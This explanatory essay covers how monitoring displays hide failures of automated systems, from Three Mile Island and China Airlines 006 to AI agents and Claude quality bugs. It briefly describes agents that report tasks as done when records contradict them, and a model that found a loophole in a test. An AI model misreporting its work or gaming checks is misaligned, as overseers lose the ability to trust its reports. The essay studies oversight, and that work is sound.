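# Monitoring displays that hide autonomous system failure from human supervisors

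## What a supervisor of an autonomous system can see, and how failure stays hidden

Automatic systems fly aircraft, run power stations and chemical plants, and write software. Most still have a supervisor, a person who watches the system and can step in but does not do the task. The supervisor often cannot see the task directly and relies on a monitoring display, which here means everything the supervisor sees or hears about the system, including gauges, charts, alarms, logs and written summaries. The display can look normal while the system is failing.

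A power failure in New York on September 17, 1991 shows how a fault can stay hidden. At 10:10 a.m., a routine generator transfer in a Lower Manhattan telephone building tripped the rectifiers, which convert alternating current into the direct current that telephone equipment needs. Backup batteries took over as designed and held the output at a steady 48 volts for more than six hours. The batteries then ran out, and at 4:40 p.m. air traffic controllers at the regional radar center and at Kennedy, LaGuardia and Newark airports simultaneously lost their radar feeds, primary radios and automated handoff links. Airlines canceled or delayed 1,174 flights. The fault was in the telephone building's power room, where the output voltage had been normal all day. Nothing had failed at the airports, as Horn (2026) points out in *How one Manhattan power room took down FAA air traffic control*.

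### Situation awareness

A supervisor of that room needed situation awareness, a term the human factors researcher Mica Endsley formally defined in 1995. IEEE's explainer *Situational Awareness* divides it into perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will probably do next. In the Manhattan case, perceiving meant reading 48 volts, comprehending meant knowing that batteries were supplying those volts because the rectifiers had stopped, and projecting meant working out that the batteries would be flat by late afternoon. A voltmeter helps only with perceiving. A display that also showed the source of the current and the hours of charge remaining would have helped with all three, and would have taken no more effort to read.

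People who do a task by hand pick up much of this awareness from the work itself. Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that manual operators of industrial plants notice odd behavior in the variables they control, and that some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. When a machine takes over control, operators lose the evidence they got from doing the work, and the display has to replace it.

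### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. It draws on existing studies and reports no new experiment. It starts from the premise that designers automate because they consider the human operator unreliable, yet leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must still check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't, and automation makes people worse at both.

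The skill needed to take over fades without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent months watching may handle the controls like a beginner, overcorrecting and sending the process into oscillation. They also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge fades too, since people retrieve best what they use often. Takeover is a bad time to be out of practice, because something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not work. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had gained from manual control, which later generations would not have. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dilemma for AI systems, whose use can erode the expertise needed to oversee them.

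Bainbridge argued that watching is harder than it looks, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She drew on laboratory studies of vigilance, which began with Norman Mackworth's work in the 1940s. Volunteers watched for occasional brief signals over a long session, and they detected fewer of them as time passed.

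The decline is well established, though "impossible" goes slightly beyond the evidence. *The vigilance decrement*, a review by Klein and Feltmate (2025), reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect. So the half-hour limit applies best to an unbroken watch without feedback, which fairly describes supervising a reliable machine.

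Bainbridge proposed giving the monitoring to an automatic system with audible alarms. But someone must then notice when the alarm system fails, and an operator will not check it closely after it has worked well for a long time. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not help much either, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

An organization installs an automatic controller because it decides faster than a person or weighs more factors. A person therefore cannot check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and the problem has grown with AI. As a partial remedy, her paper suggests making the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that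 the operator can follow, even if that makes it less efficient.

Automation can also conceal a fault by compensating for it. A controller that corrects for a disturbance keeps the measured variable where it should be, so no trend appears until the disturbance exceeds the controller's capacity. The Manhattan batteries hid the failed rectifiers in this way. Bainbridge called this effect camouflage. She recommended that "automatic systems should fail obviously" and that the automation should monitor its own variables for unusual movement. She also warned that an interface ideal for normal conditions may camouflage the start of abnormal ones.

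The other remedy is for operators to practice, either by controlling the system by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impossible, by using a simulator. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because they hardly ever need a person to step in.

### Human oversight and its layers

For AI, the most systematic recent account of the supervisor's role is the framework by Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They define human oversight as a deliberate human activity aimed at sufficiently reducing the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe, so putting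 a person in front of a screen does not by itself make oversight effective.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers that work on different timescales. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight covers many cases over days or weeks and leads to changes in the system, as when a developer notices that a diagnostic model is getting worse and retrains it. Gaube and colleagues also include a compliance layer, in which an officer enforces legal and contractual duties.

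A display can show individual cases or overall performance, and each view misses failures that the other reveals. A radiologist looking at one full scan cannot tell that the model's error rate has doubled since spring, while a developer tracking the error rate does not see the patients. Workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) suggest that giving one person both jobs does not solve this. Experts in psychology and computer science were asked to check an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers in 20 minutes, which left under 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every test individually and found this ineffective and frustrating. At any realistic volume, supervisors therefore come to depend on summaries and miss what the summaries leave out.

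A good display is only part of effective oversight, because it mainly supplies the knowledge an overseer needs to see the risk. In an earlier analysis by Sarah Sterz and others, which Faas and colleagues take up, the overseer also needs the power to change the outcome, control over their own conduct, and the intention to do the job properly.

### Monitoring as signal detection

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task: the supervisor looks for cues that something is wrong, gathers evidence, and at some point decides it is enough to act on. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) had already applied this view to inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

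The terms hit, miss and false alarm apply to both people and alarms. An alarm is a signal that something is wrong and that the operator must respond. A hit is an alarm for a real fault, a miss is a real fault without an alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm without a fault. The base rate is how often the fault occurs among all the cases checked. When the base rate is very low, even an accurate detector can produce far more false alarms than hits. Bayes' theorem gives the exact proportion.

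Signal detection theory separates two reasons why someone might miss a fault. Suppose that each case gives the observer some amount of evidence of trouble, which varies at random around one average for normal cases and a higher average for faulty ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages in units of their common spread:

d′ = (average with a fault − average without a fault) / standard deviation

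The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the observer reports a fault. Raising it reduces both false alarms and hits. A display can help by raising d′, which allows more hits with fewer false alarms. A reading of the batteries' charge would have separated the normal morning from the failing one far better than the voltage did. Telling the staff to be more suspicious of 48 volts would only have lowered their criterion.

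Researchers still disagree about whether people become less able to detect signals during a long watch or less willing to report them. In an experiment from the 1960s that Klein and Feltmate describe, observers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. When such rows were rarer, people made fewer hits and fewer false alarms. Both tended to fall further as the watch went on, while d′, a measure of sensitivity, stayed level, so the observers had become more reluctant to report a larger disk but no worse at seeing one. Other experiments, some with a much faster pace of events, found a real loss of sensitivity. People may also stop looking for stretches of time, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two changes. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026),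 in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology but consider its cause unresolved.

The disk experiment is discouraging for display designers because people were least inclined to report what they saw when events were rare. Failures of a reliable autonomous system are as rare as the rarest events in the experiment, or much rarer.

Gaube and colleagues list what monitoring needs to succeed. The relevant information has to be available in time and in one place. The supervisor has to detect it among everything else on the display and interpret it correctly. Correct interpretation depends on experience, expectations and the consequences of a wrong intervention.

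### How a display hides failure

A silent failure produces no alarm or visible sign on the display. AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal through many steps with little human input, are prone to one kind of silent failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes it as an agent leaving a task incomplete without raising an exception, returning an error code or causing an unusual delay. Most of the failures in the paper's collection were omissions, where the agent stopped before finishing the task.

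People let many silent failures through even with the work in front of them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose output sometimes contained a deliberately inserted fault. In the silent version, the faulty code still passed the automatic checks on the participant's screen. Participants had been told that these checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had also spent about half as long on those tasks, 5.8 minutes against 10.8. Many of them seem to have accepted a passing check as sufficient evidence that the code worked, although they were mostly intermediate programmers in a laboratory and had no stake in the code.

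Outside the laboratory, such failures can last for weeks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a language-model personal assistant that Wu designed and runs. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. More than 4,000 software tests kept passing through most of the failures, while a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of them. The difference is partly due to how the failures were selected, since anything the tests caught never became a silent failure.

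In one incident, a malformed character broke a request during a nightly job that looks for themes across about 290 notes. A logging mistake then put the error messages where the job expected findings. The language model at the next step turned them into a fluent, confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site where developers share AI models). No such crisis existed, but the system sent the analysis to the reader as a routine digest instead of showing an error message.

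Failures stay hidden behind a display in several ways, often more than one at a time:

- The display measures the wrong thing, as at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a light showed that a valve had received the command to close while the valve itself stood open.
- It averages the failure away, because a summary measure (one number standing for many events, such as a success rate) can stay high while every case from one customer group or one server fails.
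- It omits uncertainty, so that a guess and a well-founded estimate appear as the same plain number.
- It raises alarms that nobody believes, because most of the earlier ones were false.
- It raises too many alarms at once, and the important one passes unread in an alarm flood, commonly more than ten alarms in ten minutes.
- It lets slow change pass, since drift (a change over time in a system's inputs, behavior or accuracy) may look like nothing on any single day.
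- It falls silent when its data become invalid, as on Air France flight 447 in 2009, where the stall warning cut out during the stall because the measured airspeed was too low for the computers to accept.
- It repeats the system's own account of its work, so that an error in the work carries over into the report.

These problems need different fixes. A supervisor with perfect attention would still miss a fault that the display leaves out, so better training does little to help with a wrong measurement, a misleading average, a missing error range or a dead sensor. With alarm floods and slow drift, the information is usually on the display but hard to notice. Disbelieved alarms and an agent's plausible report are harder to classify, because the supervisor has seen the cue, thought about it and come to the wrong conclusion.

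## Choosing measurements that show the real state of the system

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor for more than two hours. Four licensed operators worked hard, but mostly on other problems, because their main instruments showed quantities that were closely related to the ones that mattered but not the same. About half the core melted, though people living nearby received only a small dose of radiation.

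In this type of reactor, water carries heat from the nuclear fuel to two steam generators, under high pressure that keeps it liquid. In the steam generators, the heat boils a separate supply of water, called feedwater, and the steam drives a turbine. Operators control the pressure with the pressurizer, a tank joined to the reactor's cooling loop, with water at the bottom and a cushion of steam on top. A relief valve opens if the pressure gets too high. If it sticks open, operators can close a second valve, the block valve.

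Two investigations reconstructed the morning in detail. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, known as the Kemeny Commission, examined the plant, its suppliers and its regulator. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) asked how far the control room itself had caused the operators' errors. They worked for the Essex Corporation, which the regulator had hired. They built a full-size mockup of the room from 280 photographs of the panels mounted on foam board, and drew up a timeline of what each operator did, and where, during the first 150 minutes. The crew from that morning then walked through it.

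### The accident as the operators saw it

At 4:00 a.m. the feedwater pumps stopped. The steam generators could no longer remove heat, so the pressure in the reactor loop rose. Within seconds the relief valve opened, as designed, and the reactor shut itself down. The pressure then fell, and about 13 seconds into the accident the control system cut the power that was holding the relief valve open. A red light on the panel went out, but the valve stayed open.

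The relief valve's indicator light showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. Its label read "Light on - RC-RV2 open", and the operators had learned to assume the valve was closed when the light was off. The plant had added the light after the valve stuck open in an incident a year earlier.

Meanwhile the emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically, and an operator noted that they were running. No water was reaching the steam generators, because a valve on each line was closed. Two lights showed that the valves were closed, but a yellow maintenance tag covered one light and the operator missed the other. The panel had no gauge for emergency feedwater flow, so it took eight minutes for someone to find and open the closed valves. The delay did not change the outcome much, but it took up the operators' attention.

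Two minutes into the accident, the low pressure set off an automatic system that injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor loop. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators had been trained never to let it fill completely, because without its steam cushion they would struggle to control the pressure. So they cut the injection to under 100 gallons a minute. According to the President's Commission, leaving the injection alone would have prevented damage to the core even with the relief valve stuck open.

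More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, in what would later commonly be called an alarm flood. The room had 750 alarm windows, which were not grouped by function or ranked by importance. A shift supervisor later testified to never having seen fewer than 52 of them lit. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind, then jammed. Craig Faust, an operator, later recalled wanting to throw the alarm panel away. The company that designed the room had recognized the danger of too many alarms but never solved the problem.

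The crew received other evidence of a leak over the next two hours. The pipe leading from the relief valve was hot, water collected in the containment building's sump, and the main pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water. The crew had an explanation for most of these signs. For example, they attributed the water in the building to a leaking steam generator. The building pressure happened to dip slightly when they isolated that generator, which seemed to confirm their explanation.

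At about 6:20 a.m. someone closed the block valve, and the reactor pressure began to rise. By then the system had lost more than a third of its water, and the top of the core was uncovered. The witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was to close the valve. Malone and colleagues credit people who had just arrived and had not spent two hours working from the wrong explanation.

### The water level that rose as water drained away

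No instrument measured the water in the reactor itself, so the operators relied on the level in the pressurizer. That works as long as the rest of the loop is full. Suppose the loop outside the pressurizer can hold C gallons, the whole system still contains W gallons of liquid water, and steam bubbles outside the pressurizer take up S gallons of space. The pressurizer then holds whatever liquid does not fit elsewhere:

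water in the pressurizer = W − (C − S)

With no steam in the loop, S is zero and the level falls gallon for gallon with the total. This no longer holds once water in the loop boils. In an invented example, C = 80 and W = 90, so the pressurizer holds 10 gallons. If 20 gallons then escape through the valve while steam bubbles grow to fill 25 gallons of the loop, the pressurizer holds 70 − (80 − 25) = 15 gallons. The level has risen by half, although the system has lost more than a fifth of its water.

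From about six minutes into the Three Mile Island accident, the pressurizer level reading went almost to the top of its scale and stayed there while the reactor emptied. Control engineer Béla Lipták blames an instrument that measured the water's volume when the operators needed to know its mass. His *What Caused the Three Mile Island Accident?* (2009) proposes a gauge that weighs the column of water between the bottom of the reactor and the top of the pressurizer. Steam weighs far less than water, so boiling would have made that reading drop.

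The operators also had no direct sign that the water was boiling. They had one instrument for pressure and another for temperature. Water boils at a higher temperature under higher pressure, so neither reading is enough by itself. The quantity they needed was the difference:

margin to boiling = boiling point at the present pressure − present temperature

For much of the first hour the loop was at about 1,015 pounds per square inch and 550°F. Water boils at about 548°F at that pressure, so there was no margin left before boiling, even though the loop was no hotter than such a reactor normally runs. An operator could have worked this out from a printed table of boiling points, but only after suspecting a need to check.

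### How much of the blame belongs to the display

Malone and colleagues found many problems in one control room. A short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. The displays on three important sub-panels failed 91% of the applicable design criteria. Operators had made about 800 changes to the room's labels to make up for poor ones.

A hidden gauge matters only if someone needs it, so the count of 503 is not very informative by itself. The panel for the relief valve's drain tank is a better example. The plant's emergency procedure listed that tank's pressure and temperature as primary symptoms of a failed relief valve. But the panel was outside the main operating area and had no chart of past readings, so an operator who walked over to it could see the current values but not whether they were rising.

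The mockup shows what the crew could have seen, but it is weaker evidence of what they looked at. For instance, the account of the valve light depends partly on an assumption that an operator checked it about three and a half minutes in.

The President's Commission agreed that the control room was seriously deficient during an accident, but it listed training first among the causes. The operators had learned that water in the pressurizer meant the core was covered. Their written procedure for a loss of coolant listed low pressure and low water level as the symptoms, but that morning the pressure was low and the level was high. They spent only 5% of their training time on simulators and had never encountered this combination there.

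The drain pipe temperature is the strongest evidence against blaming the display alone. The reading was available and correct, and it reached about 285°F. Malone and colleagues write that the operators had no real guidance on how hot was too hot. Yet one procedure treated 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve, and another called for closing the block valve at 130°F. But a valve had been leaking for some time, and the plant had run for weeks with the pipe well above 130°F, so the crew had learned to disregard high readings. A clearer gauge would not have changed that.

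In September 1977, a relief valve also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The pressurizer level rose, the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the water injection. Nothing serious followed because they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor was at only 9% power. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at the manufacturer warned in writing that operators needed clear instructions, but none were sent out. Individual carelessness is a poor explanation for the mistake, since crews at two plants made it and the shift supervisor at Three Mile Island had scored highest of all the plant's operators on the latest requalification exam.

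Either repair would probably have been enough. If a light had shown the valve's true position, the crew would very likely have closed the block valve early. If their training had explained why pressurizer level could rise during a leak, they could have left the injection on without knowing where the leak was. Pressurizer level was wrongly used as a measure of the water over the core in both the display and the training. A designer can fix the display without waiting for new training, and the President's Commission thought that relatively few and fairly cheap changes to the control room would have helped significantly.

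### Confirmed states and combined readings

The first change is to show the confirmed state next to the command. This idea predates 1979. Malone and colleagues cite a US military design standard that required a change on a display to reflect a change in how the equipment was functioning, not just the operation of a control. The standard also ruled out using an unlit lamp, which may just have a dead bulb, to mean "ready" or "completed".

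For a valve, Liptak recommends a limit switch, a small switch that the valve operates when it reaches the end of its travel. The control system compares the switch's position with the signal it sent and raises an alarm if they don't match. Liptak would fit such alarms to every automatic valve in the plant, which needs some restraint in a room that already had 750 alarm windows. The system should give the valve time to move before making the comparison, and no alarm should sound if the valve has moved as commanded.

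A limit switch can fail too, and a valve can be nearly shut and still leak, so it is better to measure the effect as well. A flow gauge on the relief valve's discharge pipe would have shown coolant leaving, whatever the light or the switch indicated. A flow gauge on the emergency feedwater lines would have shown that the running pumps were delivering no water. That second gauge might also have prevented an error at about 90 minutes, when an operator increased the feedwater to a steam generator that the crew had shut off and let the working one boil dry. Malone and colleagues think the operator used the wrong control because the panel placed the "A" valves above the "B" valves in one row and below them in the next.

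The second change is to combine readings into the quantity the operator has to judge. At Three Mile Island, that quantity was the margin to boiling, which can be calculated continuously and shown as one number. The separate pressure and temperature readings should stay visible next to it, because an error in either one makes the combined number wrong.

When direct measurement is impossible or too expensive, the designer has to use a substitute and should work out in advance which faults would stop it from tracking the real quantity. For the pressurizer level, that fault was boiling anywhere else in the loop. Boiling was also the main danger during a leak, so the substitute was least reliable when the operators most needed it.

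### Silent compensation on China Airlines flight 006

Even when a system measures the right quantity, its automation can camouflage a fault by correcting for it, as Bainbridge described. This nearly destroyed a Boeing 747 in 1985.

On February 19, 1985, China Airlines flight 006 was cruising at 41,000 feet northwest of San Francisco, with 274 people on board and the autopilot flying. The outer engine on the right wing failed to speed up with the others, and about a minute and a half later it stopped producing power. The engines on the left wing then pushed the aircraft toward the right. A pilot flying by hand would correct this mainly with the rudder. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it turned the control wheel to the left to hold the wings nearly level.

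Flight recorder data in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) show the autopilot's correction growing while the aircraft hardly moved. The autopilot could turn the control wheel by at most 22.9 degrees. The last column gives the wheel angle as a share of that limit.

| Time | Bank of the aircraft | Control wheel | Share of limit used |
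|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 2° left | 7° left | 31% |
| 10:13:10 | 3° left | 20° left | 87% |
| 10:13:43 | about 3° left | 22.9° left | 100% |
| 10:14:33 | 23° right | 22° left | 96% |
| 10:14:50 | 64° right | 20° left | captain disconnects the autopilot |

The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived. The crew became disoriented in cloud and wrongly thought their attitude instruments had failed. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the clouds. The dive tore off parts of the tail and seriously injured two people.

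The bank angle revealed little at first because the autopilot was correcting for the disturbance. If the disturbance is d, the autopilot's correction is u, and the largest correction it can apply is U, then the remaining error, which the attitude instrument shows, is d − u. As long as d is smaller than U, the autopilot sets u equal to d and the error is zero. Once d exceeds U, the error is d − U and grows with every further increase in d. Until the autopilot reaches its limit, therefore, only the correction contains information about the fault.

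The captain still had a visible warning after the autopilot reached its limit at 10:13:43. For most of the next minute, the attitude instrument showed a growing bank to the right, but the captain was watching the airspeed, which had been falling for two minutes. The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine trouble and failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also found that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. If the captain had been flying by hand, as the training manual advised for an engine failure, the pull on the wheel would have been hard to miss.

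### Norman's argument about feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman uses this flight to argue that the fault lies in poor feedback, disputing the common view that aircraft had become too automated. He asks us to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. To the captain, the flying is automatic either way. But a first officer who had to hold the wheel further and further over would probably have mentioned it, and the crew would have started looking for a cause.

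Norman supports this with two other cases. In one, from 1987, an autopilot was quietly correcting for a fuel leak that had made one wing lighter. The captain did not notice that the control wheel was turned to one side until the flight engineer mentioned that the level was dropping in a tank that was not supposed to be in use. In the other, a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated during the landing approach, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer did not realize it because this captain rarely answered even when well. This crash involved no automation, but the same lack of feedback was enough to cause it.

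The Cape Cod crash also weakens the thought experiment, which depends on crews who talk to each other. Norman cites a United Airlines simulator study that weakens it too. Captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach, and in a quarter of the trials the aircraft hit the simulated ground. A human colleague is also an unreliable source of feedback, though probably better than a silent autopilot. Norman planned to test the thought experiments formally but reports no results.

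A visible indication is of little use if it is easy to overlook. Norman acknowledges that the crews did have the information, since the autopilot physically turns the wheel in front of the pilots. But when he took part in an informal replay of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the officer who was meant to notice the wheel missed it, despite having read the report of the original incident.

Norman thought a programmer could easily write a monitor for any one kind of compensation, such as increasing wheel deflection. But nobody knew how to build a system that would detect unusual effort of any kind and report it as naturally as a colleague would. In a later essay about automated cars, Norman described the paper as an argument that automation is most dangerous when it is mostly there, because people come to expect it to do its job. This is compatible with blaming poor feedback, but it also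 makes the amount of automation part of the problem, which better feedback does not address.

### Showing effort and remaining margin

The practical remedy is to display how hard the automatic system is working and how much capacity it has left. Some aircraft now do this. The *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* describes an amber message that appears when the autopilot needs more than 75% of its roll authority, the maximum control it can apply to keep the wings level. At 100%, a different message replaces it. The alert clears only when the demand drops below 50%, so it does not flicker around a single threshold.

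On flight 006, 75% would have been a wheel angle of about 17 degrees. The wheel passed that point before 10:13:10, at least half a minute before the autopilot reached its limit and about 100 seconds before the captain disconnected it. An alert then would also have shown the crew what the problem was, which the falling airspeed did not. They would have had time to act on it, though it is impossible to know whether they would have done so.

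Ice on the wings creates a similar problem, because it builds up gradually and the autopilot corrects for it. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns in *ANM 99 01* (2022) that this can go unnoticed until the autopilot runs out of control authority and disconnects. The pilots then suddenly take over an aircraft that the autopilot could no longer fly. The FAA concludes that designers cannot assume crews will reliably notice such behavior from the ordinary cues of flying, and that crews need other cues.

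### An AI agent that issues refunds

AI agents present both problems. In an invented example, a customer asks an online shop for an $80 refund. An AI agent calls a refund tool, the tool returns "success", and the agent closes the ticket and tells the customer the money is on its way. A display that counts successful tool calls would record a completed refund.

When an agent issues a refund and the tool reports "success", that may mean only that the payment service accepted the request. The light at Three Mile Island was similarly limited, since it showed whether a relief valve had been signaled to close, not whether it had closed. The payment service might still reject the refund an hour later, or the agent might have picked the wrong order. If an earlier attempt timed out after the refund had gone through, the second attempt may have paid the customer twice.

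| Evidence | Relief valve | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The control system signals the valve to close | The agent calls the tool and receives "success" |
| Confirmed state | A limit switch shows that the valve is shut | The billing record shows one $80 refund on the right order |
| Effect | No flow in the discharge pipe | The money reaches the customer's account |

People who test agents have adopted the same distinction. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a task from its outcome. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For a refund, Anthropic suggests checking that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. The software company Salesforce describes a benchmark built on this idea and says the check should also look for unwanted changes.

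These checks were designed for testing, where the tester knows the right answer beforehand. A live display has to take the expected result from the request itself. This is easy for a refund, because the order number and amount are known. The display can list refunds that have no matching billing record after the usual processing time. The check should read the billing system directly, since the agent's report of its own work can contradict the record.

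An unexpected record is a reason for a person to look at the case, but it does not always mean that the agent failed. In one test that Anthropic describes, a Claude model failed a flight-booking task as written because it had found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better. For some tasks, no record shows whether the agent succeeded. If an agent writes a market analysis, a database check can show that the file exists but not that the analysis is right.

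Agents also compensate silently, mostly by retrying. Suppose a tool call fails with probability p, attempts are independent, and the agent tries up to four times. The agent then completes the task with probability 1 − p⁴ and makes (1 − p⁴)/(1 − p) attempts on average.

| Tool error rate | Tasks completed | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | over 99.99% | 1.02 |
| 20% | 99.84% | 1.25 |
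| 50% | 93.75% | 1.88 |

When the tool's error rate rises from 2% to 20%, the completion rate drops by less than 0.2 percentage points, which few people would notice on a chart, but the number of extra attempts per task grows about twelvefold. In practice, errors tend to come in clusters, so retries help less than the formula suggests, and the completion rate can collapse suddenly when the tool fails completely.

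Fallbacks are harder to spot. If the order database does not respond, the agent might use yesterday's copy and finish the job without reporting an error. The supervisor should be able to see what share of tasks used the copy, and that there is no other source if the copy fails too.

*Good Agent Evals Grade the Whole Loop* (2026) recommends measuring effort separately from whether the final state is correct, by counting model calls, tool calls, retries and elapsed time. A live display can show the same measurements, along with tool errors and the retries and time an agent has left before it must give up. These measurements need a baseline for each type of task, because a complicated refund takes more steps than a simple one even when nothing is wrong. The display also needs to flag unusually low effort, because an agent that quits halfway through a task makes fewer calls than one that finishes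 and could otherwise appear efficient.

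## Summarising performance without averaging a failure away

A display that measures the right thing still has to condense thousands of measurements into something a supervisor can read, usually a summary measure such as an average success rate. An average hardly changes when a failure affects only a small slice, meaning a subset of cases measured separately, such as one customer group, task type or server. Two AI companies have published unusually detailed accounts of failures that their summary measures did not show.

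### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic mistakenly began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Ordinary requests got worse answers there. Users started to complain in early August, but according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback.

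Engineers introduced two more bugs on August 25 and 26. One occasionally made a nonsensical token look likely, so a question in English might get an answer with Thai characters in the middle. The other sometimes discarded the most likely next token. The bugs affected different models on different dates. Customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google were not affected by these two bugs and seldom encountered the earlier one. The complaints therefore did not point to any one cause.

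On August 29, a change in how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers misdirected many more requests. In the worst hour, on August 31, the misdirected share reached 16%. Complaints jumped on the 29th, but nobody immediately connected them to such a routine change. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished rolling out the fix on its own platform by September 16.

About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's follow-ups were likely to go there too.

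Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, and it gives several reasons why these missed the bugs. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the score may not drop on a test that checks only the final result, much as retries kept the refund agent's completion rate high. The evaluations were also noisy, and Anthropic admits that it relied on them too heavily. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the problem.

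### How little a small slice moves an average

Anthropic did not publish success rates, so assume that the model succeeds on 90% of ordinary requests and 60% of misrouted ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average becomes

0.992 × 90% + 0.008 × 60% = 89.76%

The average has fallen by 0.24 percentage points, which is the drop within the slice multiplied by the slice's share of the traffic. On a 500-question benchmark, that is about one fewer correct answer, while chance alone typically moves the score by about seven answers either way.

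A standard formula gives the number of cases needed in each group to compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, counting changes in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size. Under the assumed success rates, the formula gives these results:

| Cases compared | Success before | Success after | Cases needed per group |
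|---|---|---|---|
| All requests, 0.8% misrouted | 90% | 89.76% | about 250,000 |
| All requests, 16% misrouted | 90% | 85.2% | about 740 |
| Misrouted requests only | 90% | 60% | about 29 |

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so diluting a drop greatly increases the sample size needed to detect it. The 29 in the last row is a little low because the formula is rough for such small groups. A standard correction raises it to about 35.

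A smaller sample is enough only if the analyst knows which server handled each request. With that record, the analyst can pull 29 cases from the suspect servers or draw a random sample of about 3,600 requests, which would include 29 misrouted ones. Without it, the analyst would need 250,000 requests.

A large service handles 250,000 requests quickly, but someone has to judge the quality of each answer. Companies often give that job to another language model. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) points out that the cost rises in proportion to traffic, so in practice most traffic goes unchecked. The paper tests a cheaper signal, the spread of the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next tokens, which indicates how unsure the model was. A small program trained on these numbers estimates the quality of each answer, and each slice of traffic is ranked by its average estimate. Graders could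 use this ranking to decide where to look first, though it might miss a fault that leaves the model confidently wrong.

### Three changes to Claude Code, each on a different slice

Claude Code users were complaining again by March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the trouble to three changes:

| Change | In effect | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, if the user kept the default |
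| Deletion of older reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, after more than an hour idle |
| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

The first change deliberately accepted slightly lower quality in Anthropic's tests for much shorter waits, but users preferred the quality. The second change contained a bug. Claude Code should have deleted the old reasoning once, when the user came back, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so the agent increasingly lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. The third change told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Combined with other changes to the prompt, this hurt the quality of the code.

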